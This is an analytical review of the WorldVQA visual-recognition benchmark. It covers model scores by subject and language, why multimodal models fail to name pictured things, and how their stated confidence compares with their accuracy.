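| Brands and logos | 260 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 32.8 |
| Vehicles and transportation | 306 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 29.2 |
| Objects and products | 437 | 48.1 | 44.7 | 27.3 |
| Locations and architecture | 512 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 26.9 |
| Nature | 326 | 45.1 | 40.6 | 26.6 |
| Culture and crafts | 506 | 47.2 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Entertainment | 511 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 21.4 |

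The conclusion is right about sports and brands, and the low average for culture also fits it. But entertainment, which covers films, television and games, is surely the core of pop culture, and it has the lowest average. It is the weakest subject for ten of the sixteen models, and thirteen of the sixteen do worse on it than on nature. The average for nature is close to those for places and products.

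Refusals can't explain the low entertainment scores, because some of the lowest came from models that answered nearly every question. Grok 4 Fast scored 8.3% and GLM-4.6V-Flash 7.8%. The two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, scored about 48%. On average, they lead the other fourteen by about 30 points in entertainment, their largest lead in any subject, and by about 19 points in nature, their smallest. The claim that models know pop culture is fairly accurate for these two, but not for most of the others.

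The sports scores are the least certain because they are based on only 142 questions. Kimi K2.5's 64.8% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and its 5.4-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is roughly eight questions. Sports and brands, the models' best subjects, make up only 13% of the questions, so they contribute little to the total scores. If all eight subjects counted equally, Gemini 3 Pro's F-score would be 48.7% and Kimi K2.5's 48.5%, which would put them even closer together.

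The annotators chose what to include in each subject, and their method did not ensure that the average film was as obscure as the average bird. A low score may mean that models are weak in that subject or that the annotators picked rarer things from it, so these results do not show that films are intrinsically harder to recognise than birds. Comparing models within a subject avoids this problem, because they all answered the same questions.

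### Chinese questions and recent products

Questions in Chinese make up 36% of the full set, but models developed in China had mixed results. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came second and ByteDance's Seed fifth, both ahead of every OpenAI model. Alibaba's larger Qwen model scored only 23.5% and Zhipu's larger GLM model 19.0%. Kimi-VL-16B, a much smaller model than Kimi K2.5, came last, even though Moonshot developed it and also wrote the test.

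Part of the difference between the Chinese models may come from size. Kimi K2.5 builds on a language model with 1.04 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as Qwen3-VL-235B. Kimi and Seed may still have a language advantage, since a model can be strong overall and even stronger in Chinese.

*SimpleVQA*, which is half Chinese and half English, gives some idea of how large a language advantage can be. Doubao-vision-pro-128k, an earlier ByteDance model, had an F-score of 53.6% in Chinese and 33.9% in English, while GPT-4o scored 50.1% and 48.1%. On a set that is 36% Chinese, a gap like Doubao's would raise a model's score about 7 points above its score on the English questions alone.

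An advantage of that size would matter a great deal when comparing Kimi K2.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, and it could also change Seed's position relative to Claude Opus 4.5. Without separate scores for each language, it is unknown whether Kimi or Seed has such an advantage on WorldVQA. The marking should not favour either language, because Moonshot told the judge to ignore whether an answer was in Chinese or English.

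Some other tests limit how recent their subjects can be, so that older models aren't at a disadvantage. Every question in SimpleQA had to be answerable as of the end of 2023, so a model trained on data up to then could in principle know all the answers. *SimpleVQA* has a similar rule, with a cut-off of 1 September 2024. Zhou and colleagues describe no such rule, so questions like the one about the iPhone 17 Pro could be included. Another sample question asks for Bayle the Dread, a dragon from an expansion to the game Elden Ring that came out in June 2024, a month after GPT-4o.

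Two samples are too few to show how common such questions are. If they made up 2% of the set, they could lower an older model's score by at most 2 points. That would be too little to explain the gap between GPT-4o and the top models, but enough to change its rank among models with similar scores. Recency is also unlikely to explain the low entertainment scores. GPT-4o is the oldest of OpenAI's three models on the list, yet it scored 19.1% in entertainment, slightly above GPT-5.1's 18.5% and well above Grok 4.1 Fast's 11.4%.

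The effect may be larger for models released after the test. A model trained on data from late 2025 may have learned about the iPhone 17 Pro, so it can score a few points higher than its predecessor without being better at recognising things in general.

### Notable people

The ninth subject, notable people, has 500 questions. Moonshot AI omitted the scores of all ten closed models (those whose weights are not public) because they refused to answer too often. Among the six open models, Kimi K2.5 had the highest F-score at 50.9%, followed by Qwen3-VL-235B at 26.2%. The other four scored between 7.4% and 13.1%.

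Leaving the questions about people out of the overall scores is reasonable for a test of knowledge, because a model may recognize someone it refuses to name. It also put Moonshot's own model at a disadvantage. With those 500 questions included, Kimi K2.5 would have scored about 47.0% overall. Gemini 3 Pro would have fallen to 40.6% if it had refused to answer all of them, and would have needed to name about 44% of the people correctly to stay in first place.

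Zhou and colleagues kept these 500 questions out of the public release because of copyright concerns. Their dataset card doesn't explain why those concerns apply only to pictures of people, when the rest of the set includes film images and company logos. Other laboratories can rerun the 3,000 questions behind the headline scores, but they cannot check Kimi K2.5's 50.9%.

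## Why models fail to name what they see

Zhou and colleagues argue that WorldVQA's hardest questions are difficult because they show rare things. They compared the difficulty tiers with how common each name is, and the result supports their explanation but does not rule out other causes. Experiments by other teams suggest that missing knowledge does explain many failures, but that models also sometimes fail to name things they know.

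### Rarer names in the harder tiers

To estimate how common each thing is, Zhou and colleagues looked up its name in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an open method for building training sets from web images and captions. The vocabulary ranks words and names by frequency. The researchers gave each name a percentile, with 0 for the most common, and plotted a bell curve fitted to the percentiles for each subject and tier. The plots include a fourth tier called "trivial", presumably the questions that all five screening models answered.

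The curves for trivial and easy questions peak close to 0, and those for medium and hard questions lie further towards the rare end. The pattern is not circular, because the models' answers did not affect the word counts.

The strength of the pattern is hard to tell because Zhou and colleagues give no correlation coefficient and show fitted bell curves instead of individual questions. Bell curves also fit these data badly, since many percentiles are close to 0 and none can be below it. The tiers differ on average, but a name's rarity could still be a weak guide to whether a particular question is hard.

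Zhou and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the difficulty comes from "genuine knowledge scarcity" and not from unclear images or annotation errors. That goes too far, because annotation errors could produce the same pattern. An unusual reference answer such as "Greek Hound" is rare in any word count, and the judge model may fail to match a correct answer to it. Enough such reference answers would fill the hard tier with rare names even if the models recognised everything in the pictures.

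Rare things may also be harder to tell apart by eye. A rare bird may have several close relatives that differ from it only in small markings, whereas few things look like the Eiffel Tower. The human review of the hard questions is better evidence that the pictures were clear, but a model can still fail to recognize what is clear to a person. Its errors could therefore have causes other than scarce knowledge or unclear images.

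Word frequency is also an imperfect measure of how often a thing appears in pictures. One of WorldVQA's sample answers is *Your Name*, a Japanese animated film. A count of those two words in web captions would mostly pick up captions unrelated to the film. Frequency doesn't predict scores very well across subjects, either. People's names are more common in the vocabulary than most others, yet four of the six open models scored lower on people than on the other eight subjects together. Refusals may explain some of the gap.

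### How training frequency affects recognition

Older research gives the rarity explanation firmer support. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues measured how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets of about 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and 24 generated images.

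Their counts were more careful than a word count. They searched the captions for each concept, used a separate program to tag what each picture showed, and counted the pairs in which the caption and the picture agreed. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and test. Every tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of percentage points of accuracy. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy from 30% to 40%, reaching 50% would take about 10,000. This makes the long tail hard to learn, because even the whole web may not hold 10,000 pictures of a rare thing.

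Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training set is more likely to contain pictures resembling the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more common concepts. The same pattern held for models trained on 30 million artificial picture-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts.

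Two of their other results are relevant to Moonshot's use of MetaCLIP. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the training set, the caption and the picture had no concept in common, so caption counts are an inaccurate measure of how often things are pictured. The relationship still held with caption counts alone. The counts also correlated strongly between training sets (0.63 to 0.97), so a public vocabulary is a reasonable substitute for a company's private data. Word frequency is probably good enough to show a broad trend, but it is less reliable for a film title than for the ordinary nouns, such as "goldfish", that made up much of the 2024 list.

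The same team built a test from the 290 rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for more powerful models. But CLIP models pick a name from a list, which is easier than producing one, so these figures don't apply directly to WorldVQA.

Later work on multimodal models found that size alone is a poor guide to recognition. In *ChineseSimpleVQA*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 models in Chinese to name the main object in each of 1,100 pictures. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size mattered less across families. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly named 39.5% of the objects, slightly more than InternVL2.5-78B (36.2%) and Llama-vision-90B (37.2%), which are more than ten times its size. Gu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the quality of the training that links pictures to text,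 but they did not vary the training to test it.

### Three places where naming can fail

In a typical multimodal model, an image encoder first turns the picture into lists of numbers. The language model then has to produce a name from those numbers. One WorldVQA question shows how this process can fail at different points. The picture shows a long lake, and the answer is the Dead Sea. The rectangular pools at its southern end are evaporation ponds, which distinguish it from other long lakes.

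The encoder may lose the detail, leaving the language model nothing it could recognise as ponds. The model may detect the ponds but not connect them to the Dead Sea, even though it has learned that the lake has evaporation ponds. Or it may never have learned what the Dead Sea looks like, so a clearer picture would not help. It may not even have learned the name of an obscure bird.

Rarity could cause any of these failures. Image encoders also learn from captioned pictures, including the CLIP model used in LLaVA, an early family of open multimodal models. If few captions in the training data depend on a bird's wing markings, training does little to make the encoder preserve them. The frequency evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a model's "eyes" or its "brain" is at fault, the question WorldVQA was meant to help answer.

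### What happens when the model is given the name

Several teams have tried to find out why models answer wrongly by asking a question about a picture, then supplying the name of what it shows. If a model answers correctly only after it is given the name, it had the fact it needed but failed to identify what was in the picture.

*SimpleVQA* tests whether a model's wrong answers come from misunderstanding the image or from missing background knowledge. If a model can't say what year the person in a picture was born, for example, the researchers first ask only who the person is. If the model fails again, they attribute the error to its understanding of the image. In a separate run, they add the correct name to the original question as a hint, and if the answer is still wrong, they attribute the error to missing background knowledge. They tried this with three multimodal models on 569 questions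 for which the recognition question differed from the original.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, wrote two versions of each of 500 questions. One version refers to a picture, such as a billboard advertising a brand, and asks when the brand announced its commitment to precious metals. The other names the brand (Piaget) and needs no picture. They measure the cost of having to use the picture as

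relative degradation = (text accuracy − image accuracy) / text accuracy

GPT-4o scored 77.6% with text and 67.6% with pictures, a relative drop of 12.9%. Across 14 models, the relative drop ranged from 12.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 42.6% for a small LLaVA model. On the 129 hardest questions, GPT-4o's relative drop rose to 34.3%.

Giving the model the name made much less difference in a more recent test. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 questions about photographs. The questions draw on databases of facts about named things. The model could name the thing in 35% of the photographs in one set and 47% in the other. It answered only 6% and 11% of the questions from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when given the name.

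The last column of the table shows the net share of wrong answers that disappeared when the model had the name. It is calculated here from the published accuracies.

| Test | Model | Accuracy from the picture | Accuracy with the name | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimpleVQA* | GPT-4o | 56.2% | 61.7% | 12% |
| *SimpleVQA* | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7% | 64.2% | 26% |
| *SimpleVQA* | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.4% | 70.0% | 33% |
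| *VisualSimpleQA* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.0% | 72.8% | 24% |
| *VisualSimpleQA* | GPT-4o | 67.6% | 77.6% | 31% |
| *VisualSimpleQA* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.4% | 77.4% | 41% |
| *GraphSeer*, first set | Qwen3.5-27B | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| *GraphSeer*, second set | Qwen3.5-27B | 11% | 14% | 3% |

These shares are all well below the two-thirds implied by the ViQuAE results of Min and colleagues, who call recognition the bottleneck. Gu and colleagues also found that recognition played a smaller role. They asked a second question about each picture, which required a fact about the object. Four of the leading models of early 2025 had failed to recognise the object in less than half of the cases where they got the second question wrong.

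These results don't really contradict each other, because the share of errors due to recognition depends on how hard the things are to recognise compared with how obscure the facts are. On ViQuAE the models produced most of the facts once they had the name, whereas in *GraphSeer* the model rarely produced the expected fact even with the name. Recognition is therefore the bottleneck on ViQuAE and tests like it, but this isn't true of multimodal models in general.

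Supplying the name also doesn't explain why the model couldn't produce it. The reduced questions in *SimpleVQA* are the same kind as WorldVQA's, so a failure on one leaves the cause just as uncertain, and blaming the model's understanding of the image assumes a cause that the failure doesn't establish.

Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating the role of vision. They rated each picture's visual difficulty by its resolution, how much of the image the relevant thing fills, whether the question requires a specific identification, and whether any text in the picture gives a hint. Questions that GPT-4o could answer in text but not from the picture tended to have higher visual difficulty than those it answered both ways. This suggests that poor vision causes some failures even when the model has the relevant fact. However, making a specific identification depends partly on knowledge, and the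 combined rating doesn't show how much of the effect came from that factor.

### From image to name inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal state as it processes a picture. A language model has a series of layers, each of which refines the output of the one before. When a question names its subject in text, the early layers retrieve much of what the model knows about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) suspected that some multimodal models recognise the thing in a picture only after these early layers, too late for them to retrieve that knowledge.

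Fourteen models answered questions about things in Wikipedia pictures, and the test kept only the pictures that a model could identify. Even so, 11 of the 14 recalled fewer facts from the picture than the corresponding language model did from the thing's name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions from pictures, compared with 30% for the language model it was built on. For GPT-4o, the figures were 73% and 77%.

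To find out in which layers recognition happens, Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the state of each layer to predict which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed. In three LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly on the early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards. They did well on every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more training on pictures.

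The researchers then took questions that the LLaVA models got wrong and their language models got right. They took what the language model's early layers had computed from the name and copied it into the multimodal model. This closed 35% of the gap on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same results at random positions. So the facts were lost partly because the name arrived late, at least in these older models.

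Venhoff and colleagues discarded the pictures that a model misidentified, so their study reveals little about why naming fails. But it shows that a model can hold information about a picture without being able to use it. It also suggests why written reasoning might help. Once a model has written down what it recognises, the words go through the early layers like any other text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Pixtral-12B's score from 36% to 48% and GPT-4o's from 73% to 79%, although LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell by one point.

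### How a visual clue helps a model find the name

Min and colleagues applied a similar idea to naming. They noticed that when a model's written reasoning led to the right name, the reasoning often included one telling detail, which they call an entity-recall clue. In one painting of two bearded men, the clue is a pair of keys, the traditional symbol of Saint Peter. A model that missed the keys described two scholars in discussion and gave the title of a different painting.

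They tested whether such clues cause the improvement by writing them into the models' reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the correct answers, proposed clues for each picture. GPT-6 Luna then removed any that were not visible in the picture, any that gave away the answer, and any that were not enough for it to name the thing without seeing the picture.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Each model answered every question eight times, and the researchers kept the questions that it got right at least once but not every time. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed to answer these. The researchers then took reasoning that had ended in a wrong name, cut it off just before or just after the first wrong suggestion, inserted some text, and let the model continue.

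| Text inserted | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| A clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| A general description of the picture | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

The changes are relative to inserting nothing. Clues helped all four models at both positions. More description hardly helped, so the amount of reasoning matters less than whether the model finds the right detail.

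The size of the effect needs careful interpretation because the clues were very strong hints, each chosen so that another model could name the thing from the clue alone. The experiment also excluded questions that a model never got right, the kind used to build WorldVQA's hard tier. Although the results show that models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have, they can't show how often models lack that knowledge.

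Min and colleagues next trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to look for clues. Their method, ClueRL, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training strengthens whatever did better than average. Each model answered every training question eight times. GPT-6 Luna gave one reward for a correct name and a separate one for reasoning that stated a clue. Every token in a response received credit according to how its answer compared with the other seven. The tokens that stated a clue received an additional credit:

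extra credit = λ × (average response length / length of the clue) × (clue reward relative to the other attempts)

The constant λ sets how much clues count. The length ratio compensates for a clue being only a few words in a long piece of reasoning. When the researchers removed either this scaling or the restriction to the clue's own words, Qwen3.5-4B did no better on a validation set than with ordinary training for correct answers.

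The researchers kept the image encoder frozen and removed every training picture whose subject appeared in a test. They then tested the models on WorldVQA's 1,874 English questions, averaging accuracy over eight responses to each.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Imitating its own correct responses | 17.7% | 21.0% |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 18.3% | 21.1% |
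| Rewards for correct answers and general perception | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| ClueRL | 19.0% | 22.3% |

ClueRL scored highest on both models, but the gains of 1.5 and 1.8 points are about 28 and 34 more correct answers. On the smaller model, it beat training that rewarded only correct answers by just 0.7 points, about as much as scores vary from one set of responses to the next. The results are therefore stronger evidence that training on naming helps than that the clues do. ClueRL also led by small margins on two other naming tests and three tests of facts about pictured things.

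In the Dead Sea question, the original Qwen3.5-9B mistook the evaporation ponds for a channel system and answered "Sea of Galilee". After ordinary reinforcement learning, it mistook them for a solar farm and gave the same answer. Only the ClueRL version identified the ponds and named the lake correctly. All three versions used the same frozen encoder, so the encoder had supplied enough information to recognise the ponds, and the language model in the other two versions misinterpreted it. One example can't show how common this failure is, but the overall gains must also have come from better use of the encoder's output.

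### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

ClueRL worked on new subjects even though it taught models nothing about them, which should not have happened if models failed only because they had never learned the names. This result is the clearest conflict with Zhou and colleagues' account. Min and colleagues, however, call the two views complementary, because broader training data would give a model more knowledge and better reasoning would help it use the knowledge it has.

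Their own figures suggest that missing knowledge is the larger problem, at least for small models. They found clues in only 30.4% of the WorldVQA pictures. On those pictures, the original Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a clue in its reasoning 59.0% of the time but answered correctly only 25.9% of the time. Even if every correct answer followed from a clue, the model must have mentioned a clue and still given a wrong name at least 33.1% of the time (59.0 − 25.9). For Qwen3.5-9B, the minimum is 31.9%. GPT-6 Luna could name each thing from its clue alone, so the smaller models had most likely never learned the connection between the clue and the name. ClueRL raised both minimums slightly, to 35.0% and 34.1%, because it increased mentions of clues more than it increased correct answers.

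Clues also explain only part of ClueRL's gain. On pictures with a clue, accuracy rose by 2.3 points for both models. On pictures without one, it rose by 1.0 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. But there are more than twice as many pictures without a clue, so they account for about half of the smaller model's improvement and 60% of the larger one's. Min and colleagues suggest that the training makes a model look more closely even when no single detail is decisive. For example, a bird's overall appearance may be enough to identify it, even if it has no feature that a short phrase could describe.

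The gap between small and large models supports the same conclusion. Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3% on the full public set, about 26 points more than Qwen3.5-9B scored on the English questions. The comparison is rough because the question sets and judge models differ, but the gap is more than ten times the improvement ClueRL achieved. Kimi may also reason better, but since it is a much larger model, its lead more likely comes from knowing many more names than from just looking more carefully.

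Gu and colleagues found signs of both problems when they had models answer 100 recognition questions 100 times each and scored the best attempt. Accuracy rose over roughly the first 30 attempts and then levelled off. A single answer therefore understates what a model can name, although some of the rise may come from lucky guesses. The levelling off suggests that the models could not name some things however often they tried.

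Unreliable recall may itself result from rarity. If a model has seen only a few training examples of a thing, the link between the thing's appearance and its name could be weak, working on one attempt and failing on the next. In that case, the frequency evidence and the clue experiments would reflect the same failures, and more training examples or better reasoning could each fix some of them. Researchers could test this by combining the two sets of data and checking whether the names a model gets right only some of the time are rarer than those it always gets right and more common than those it always gets wrong.

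## Stated confidence compared with accuracy

A wrong name does less harm if it comes with low stated confidence, because the user then has a reason to check it. To compare confidence with accuracy, Zhou and colleagues asked some of the models to state their confidence in each answer. Stated confidence was far higher than accuracy, although the choice of hard questions probably accounts for part of the gap.

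### The confidence experiment

For this test, Zhou and colleagues again asked models for as much detail as possible, but they also asked for a best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Asking for a guess makes a model less likely to skip questions, so GPT-5.1, which skipped about one in six in the main test, probably answered more here. The researchers don't report accuracy under the new prompt.

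Zhou and colleagues' chart covers only five models, none from Anthropic, xAI or ByteDance, and they don't explain how they chose them. Four are from the main table, and the fifth is the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B, which appears alongside the Instruct version. Moonshot AI still called the overconfidence "universal", and The Decoder reported it for every model tested.

Their main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

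ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 80 of every 100 answers, and 48% of those answers are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 20, and 40% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 47 and 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 20 = 41.6 points.

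The second measure, the slope, is meant to show how closely accuracy follows confidence. Its ideal value is 1, and Zhou and colleagues interpret values well below 1 as overconfidence. The table also gives each model's accuracy in the main test and this report's estimate of its average confidence.

| Model | ECE (points) | Slope | Accuracy in the main test | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
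| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 0.550 | 46.3% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3 | 0.396 | 24.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0 | 0.541 | 47.4% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 64.8 | 0.261 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 69.0 | 0.252 | 23.5% | 93% |

Average stated confidence is estimated here by adding expected calibration error (ECE) to accuracy. The estimate is exact if the model was overconfident at every confidence level and as accurate as in the main test. There is no estimate for the Thinking version of Qwen because Moonshot's reports list the 23.5% score under different Qwen versions.

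These estimates suggest that the ECE ranking depends heavily on accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen Instruct stated almost the same average confidence, so the 25-point difference in their ECE comes almost entirely from the 24-point difference in their accuracy. GPT-5.1 stated much lower confidence than Gemini but had nearly the same ECE, because it was right about half as often. Zhou and colleagues partly recognise this. They note that GPT-5.1 was the only model to make real use of low confidence levels, and they call its confidence estimates more honest than its ECE suggests.

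The comparison between Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is fairer, because their accuracy was similar. Kimi's ECE is 6.1 points lower, too large a gap to be explained by chance with about 3,000 questions. Kimi was somewhat better calibrated than Gemini, but its stated confidence was still far higher than its accuracy.

Gemini stated at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of cases. If it got 47.4% of the questions right, at most 56% of these high-confidence answers were correct (47.4 / 85), even if they included all its correct answers. It would therefore have given a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence on more than a third of all questions.

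### What ECE and the slope leave out

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. For example, a model that gets 47% of its answers right and states 47% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. A second model with the same accuracy might state 90% confidence for every correct answer and 10% for every wrong one. Its ECE would be worse, at 10 points, but the user could tell exactly which answers were right.

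Two other measures distinguish these models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 50%, the same as random confidence values would, and the second scores 100%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.249 and the second 0.01.

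ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 leading language models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report neither the Brier score nor AUROC for WorldVQA.

The slope doesn't seem to solve this problem. Moonshot AI describes it as a measure of "correlation and sensitivity", but neither the paper nor the announcement gives a formula. The published values are close to accuracy divided by average confidence. For Kimi K2.5 this ratio is 46.3 / 84.2 = 0.550, the same as the published slope, and for Qwen Instruct it is 0.254, against a published 0.252. The two values are further apart for Gemini (0.519 and 0.541) and GPT-5.1 (0.367 and 0.396). If the slope is roughly this ratio, the model that always states 47% would also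 get a perfect slope of 1.

The problem also occurs with real models. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, for its confidence on thirteen visual tests. It was right 92.0% of the time on a counting test, with an ECE of 2.5 points, and 17.1% of the time on a set of competition maths problems, with an ECE of 79.4 points. Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on either test, with AUROCs of 52% and 50%, even though ECE alone would suggest excellent calibration on the first and terrible calibration on the second. The figures fit a model that stated about 95% confidence regardless of the question.

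### Whether the choice of questions explains the overconfidence

People, too, are more overconfident on harder questions, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued that researchers had partly created the overconfidence they measured by picking difficult or misleading questions. They compared this to a wine collector who asks a friend to guess where a wine comes from, but sometimes picks an unusual bottle. The friend's confidence may be right for wine in general but too high for those bottles.

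To test the idea, the researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of two-choice questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the other, they drew 25 large West German cities at random and asked which city in each of the 300 possible pairs had more inhabitants.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy when "100% confident" |
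|---|---|---|---|
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 72.4% |
| Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | 90.8% |

The students were overconfident by 13.8 points on the selected questions but not on the random ones. The overconfidence returned when the researchers picked out 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge questions, so the subject matter was not the cause. In a second experiment with 97 other students, overconfidence was about 14 to 16 points on the selected questions and 2 to 4 points on random city pairs.

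The objection applies to WorldVQA, because Moonshot dropped the questions that all five screening models answered correctly and removed some of the other easy ones. A model that gives 1,000 answers at 85% confidence and gets 850 right has an ECE of zero. If a test designer removes 700 of the questions it got right, 150 of the remaining 300 answers are right, so the same model now has an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 35 points.

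Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Gemini's 44-point gap on 3,000 questions means it needed about 1,320 more correct answers to match its stated confidence. Adding back a removed question that Gemini would have answered correctly at 91% confidence would reduce that shortfall by only about 0.09 of an answer. For selection to explain the whole gap, Moonshot would have had to remove roughly 15,000 such questions, five times as many as it kept, or more if Gemini was more confident on easy questions. The true number is unknown, but 15,000 seems too many for ten annotators.

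Comparisons between models on the same questions also suggest that selection is only part of the cause. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence on several visual tests, including VisualSimpleQA and MathVision, a set of maths problems.

| Model | VisualSimpleQA accuracy | VisualSimpleQA ECE (points) | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE (points) |
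|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.6% | 8.5 | 56.0% | 11.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 70.6% | 14.5 | 51.0% | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1% | 27.5 | 43.0% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6% | 37.1 | 40.8% | 58.0 |

On MathVision, o1 was only 5 points less accurate than o3, but its ECE was four times as high. Both models answered the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. Hard questions tend to increase overconfidence, but o3's confidence was fairly close to its accuracy even though it got nearly half of these wrong. Xuan and colleagues did not test o3 on WorldVQA, where it might have done worse.

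Even if selection explained the whole gap, the result would matter to anyone who asks about obscure things. A model's good record on robins does not help a birdwatcher who photographs a Chestnut Shortwing and gets a wrong name at 95% confidence. People also need less help naming things they already recognise, so rare subjects may be among those for which they rely on a model most. For these users, a model's confidence is useful only if it falls as the subject gets harder. In the example of the 1,000 answers, confidence stayed at 85% throughout, so the model was well calibrated on average but misleading on the hard questions.

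This reply is not fully convincing, because Moonshot chose the questions both for their rarity and for models' failure to answer them. Choosing questions that models failed can make a model look overconfident even when its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. If a designer keeps only the 20 failures, the model appears to have been 80% confident and always wrong, even though its confidence matched its accuracy on the full set. A fairer test would choose questions by a measure that doesn't depend on models' answers, such as how common each name is, and compare confidence with accuracy separately for common and rare things.

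The students also estimated how many questions they had got right in each block of 50. On the selected questions, where their confidence in individual answers was far too high, these estimates were on average only about one answer too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues took this to mean that people think differently about a single answer and a run of answers, though other psychologists dispute that people judge frequencies well in general. Researchers could easily ask a model for the same estimate after a batch of WorldVQA pictures. If the estimate were accurate, the user would know roughly how many answers were wrong, but not which ones.

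### How training affects confidence

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence comes from training data with too few examples of uncertainty and from "alignment strategies favoring assertiveness". They tested neither cause, and they acknowledge that they have not measured how reinforcement learning affects calibration on this task. Other research from 2025 and 2026 gives fairly good evidence that training can cause overconfidence, but most of it used small models and text.

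The usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whether the model states 50% or 99%, so nothing in it discourages overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here *correct* is 1 or 0. If the model's true chance of being right is *p* and it states confidence *c*, the average penalty is

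p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on *c*, so the penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals *p*. If the true chance is 50%, for example, the average penalty is 0.4525 for a stated confidence of 95% and 0.25 for a stated confidence of 50%. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the version with the penalty improved it and kept accuracy high.

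Several teams have since found the same harm from rewarding correctness alone. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared reward schemes on three small models, and the correctness-only reward generally produced the most overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training made Qwen3-8B more accurate but worse calibrated, raising its average confidence from about 88% to more than 98%. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a small model was well calibrated after training to imitate example answers, but two reward-based methods made it overconfident.

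Training models to follow instructions and please human raters may similarly harm calibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less so afterward, even when their accuracy improves. The paper also attributes poor calibration to tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, since guessing can then raise a score but never lower it. WorldVQA's headline accuracy has the same flaw.

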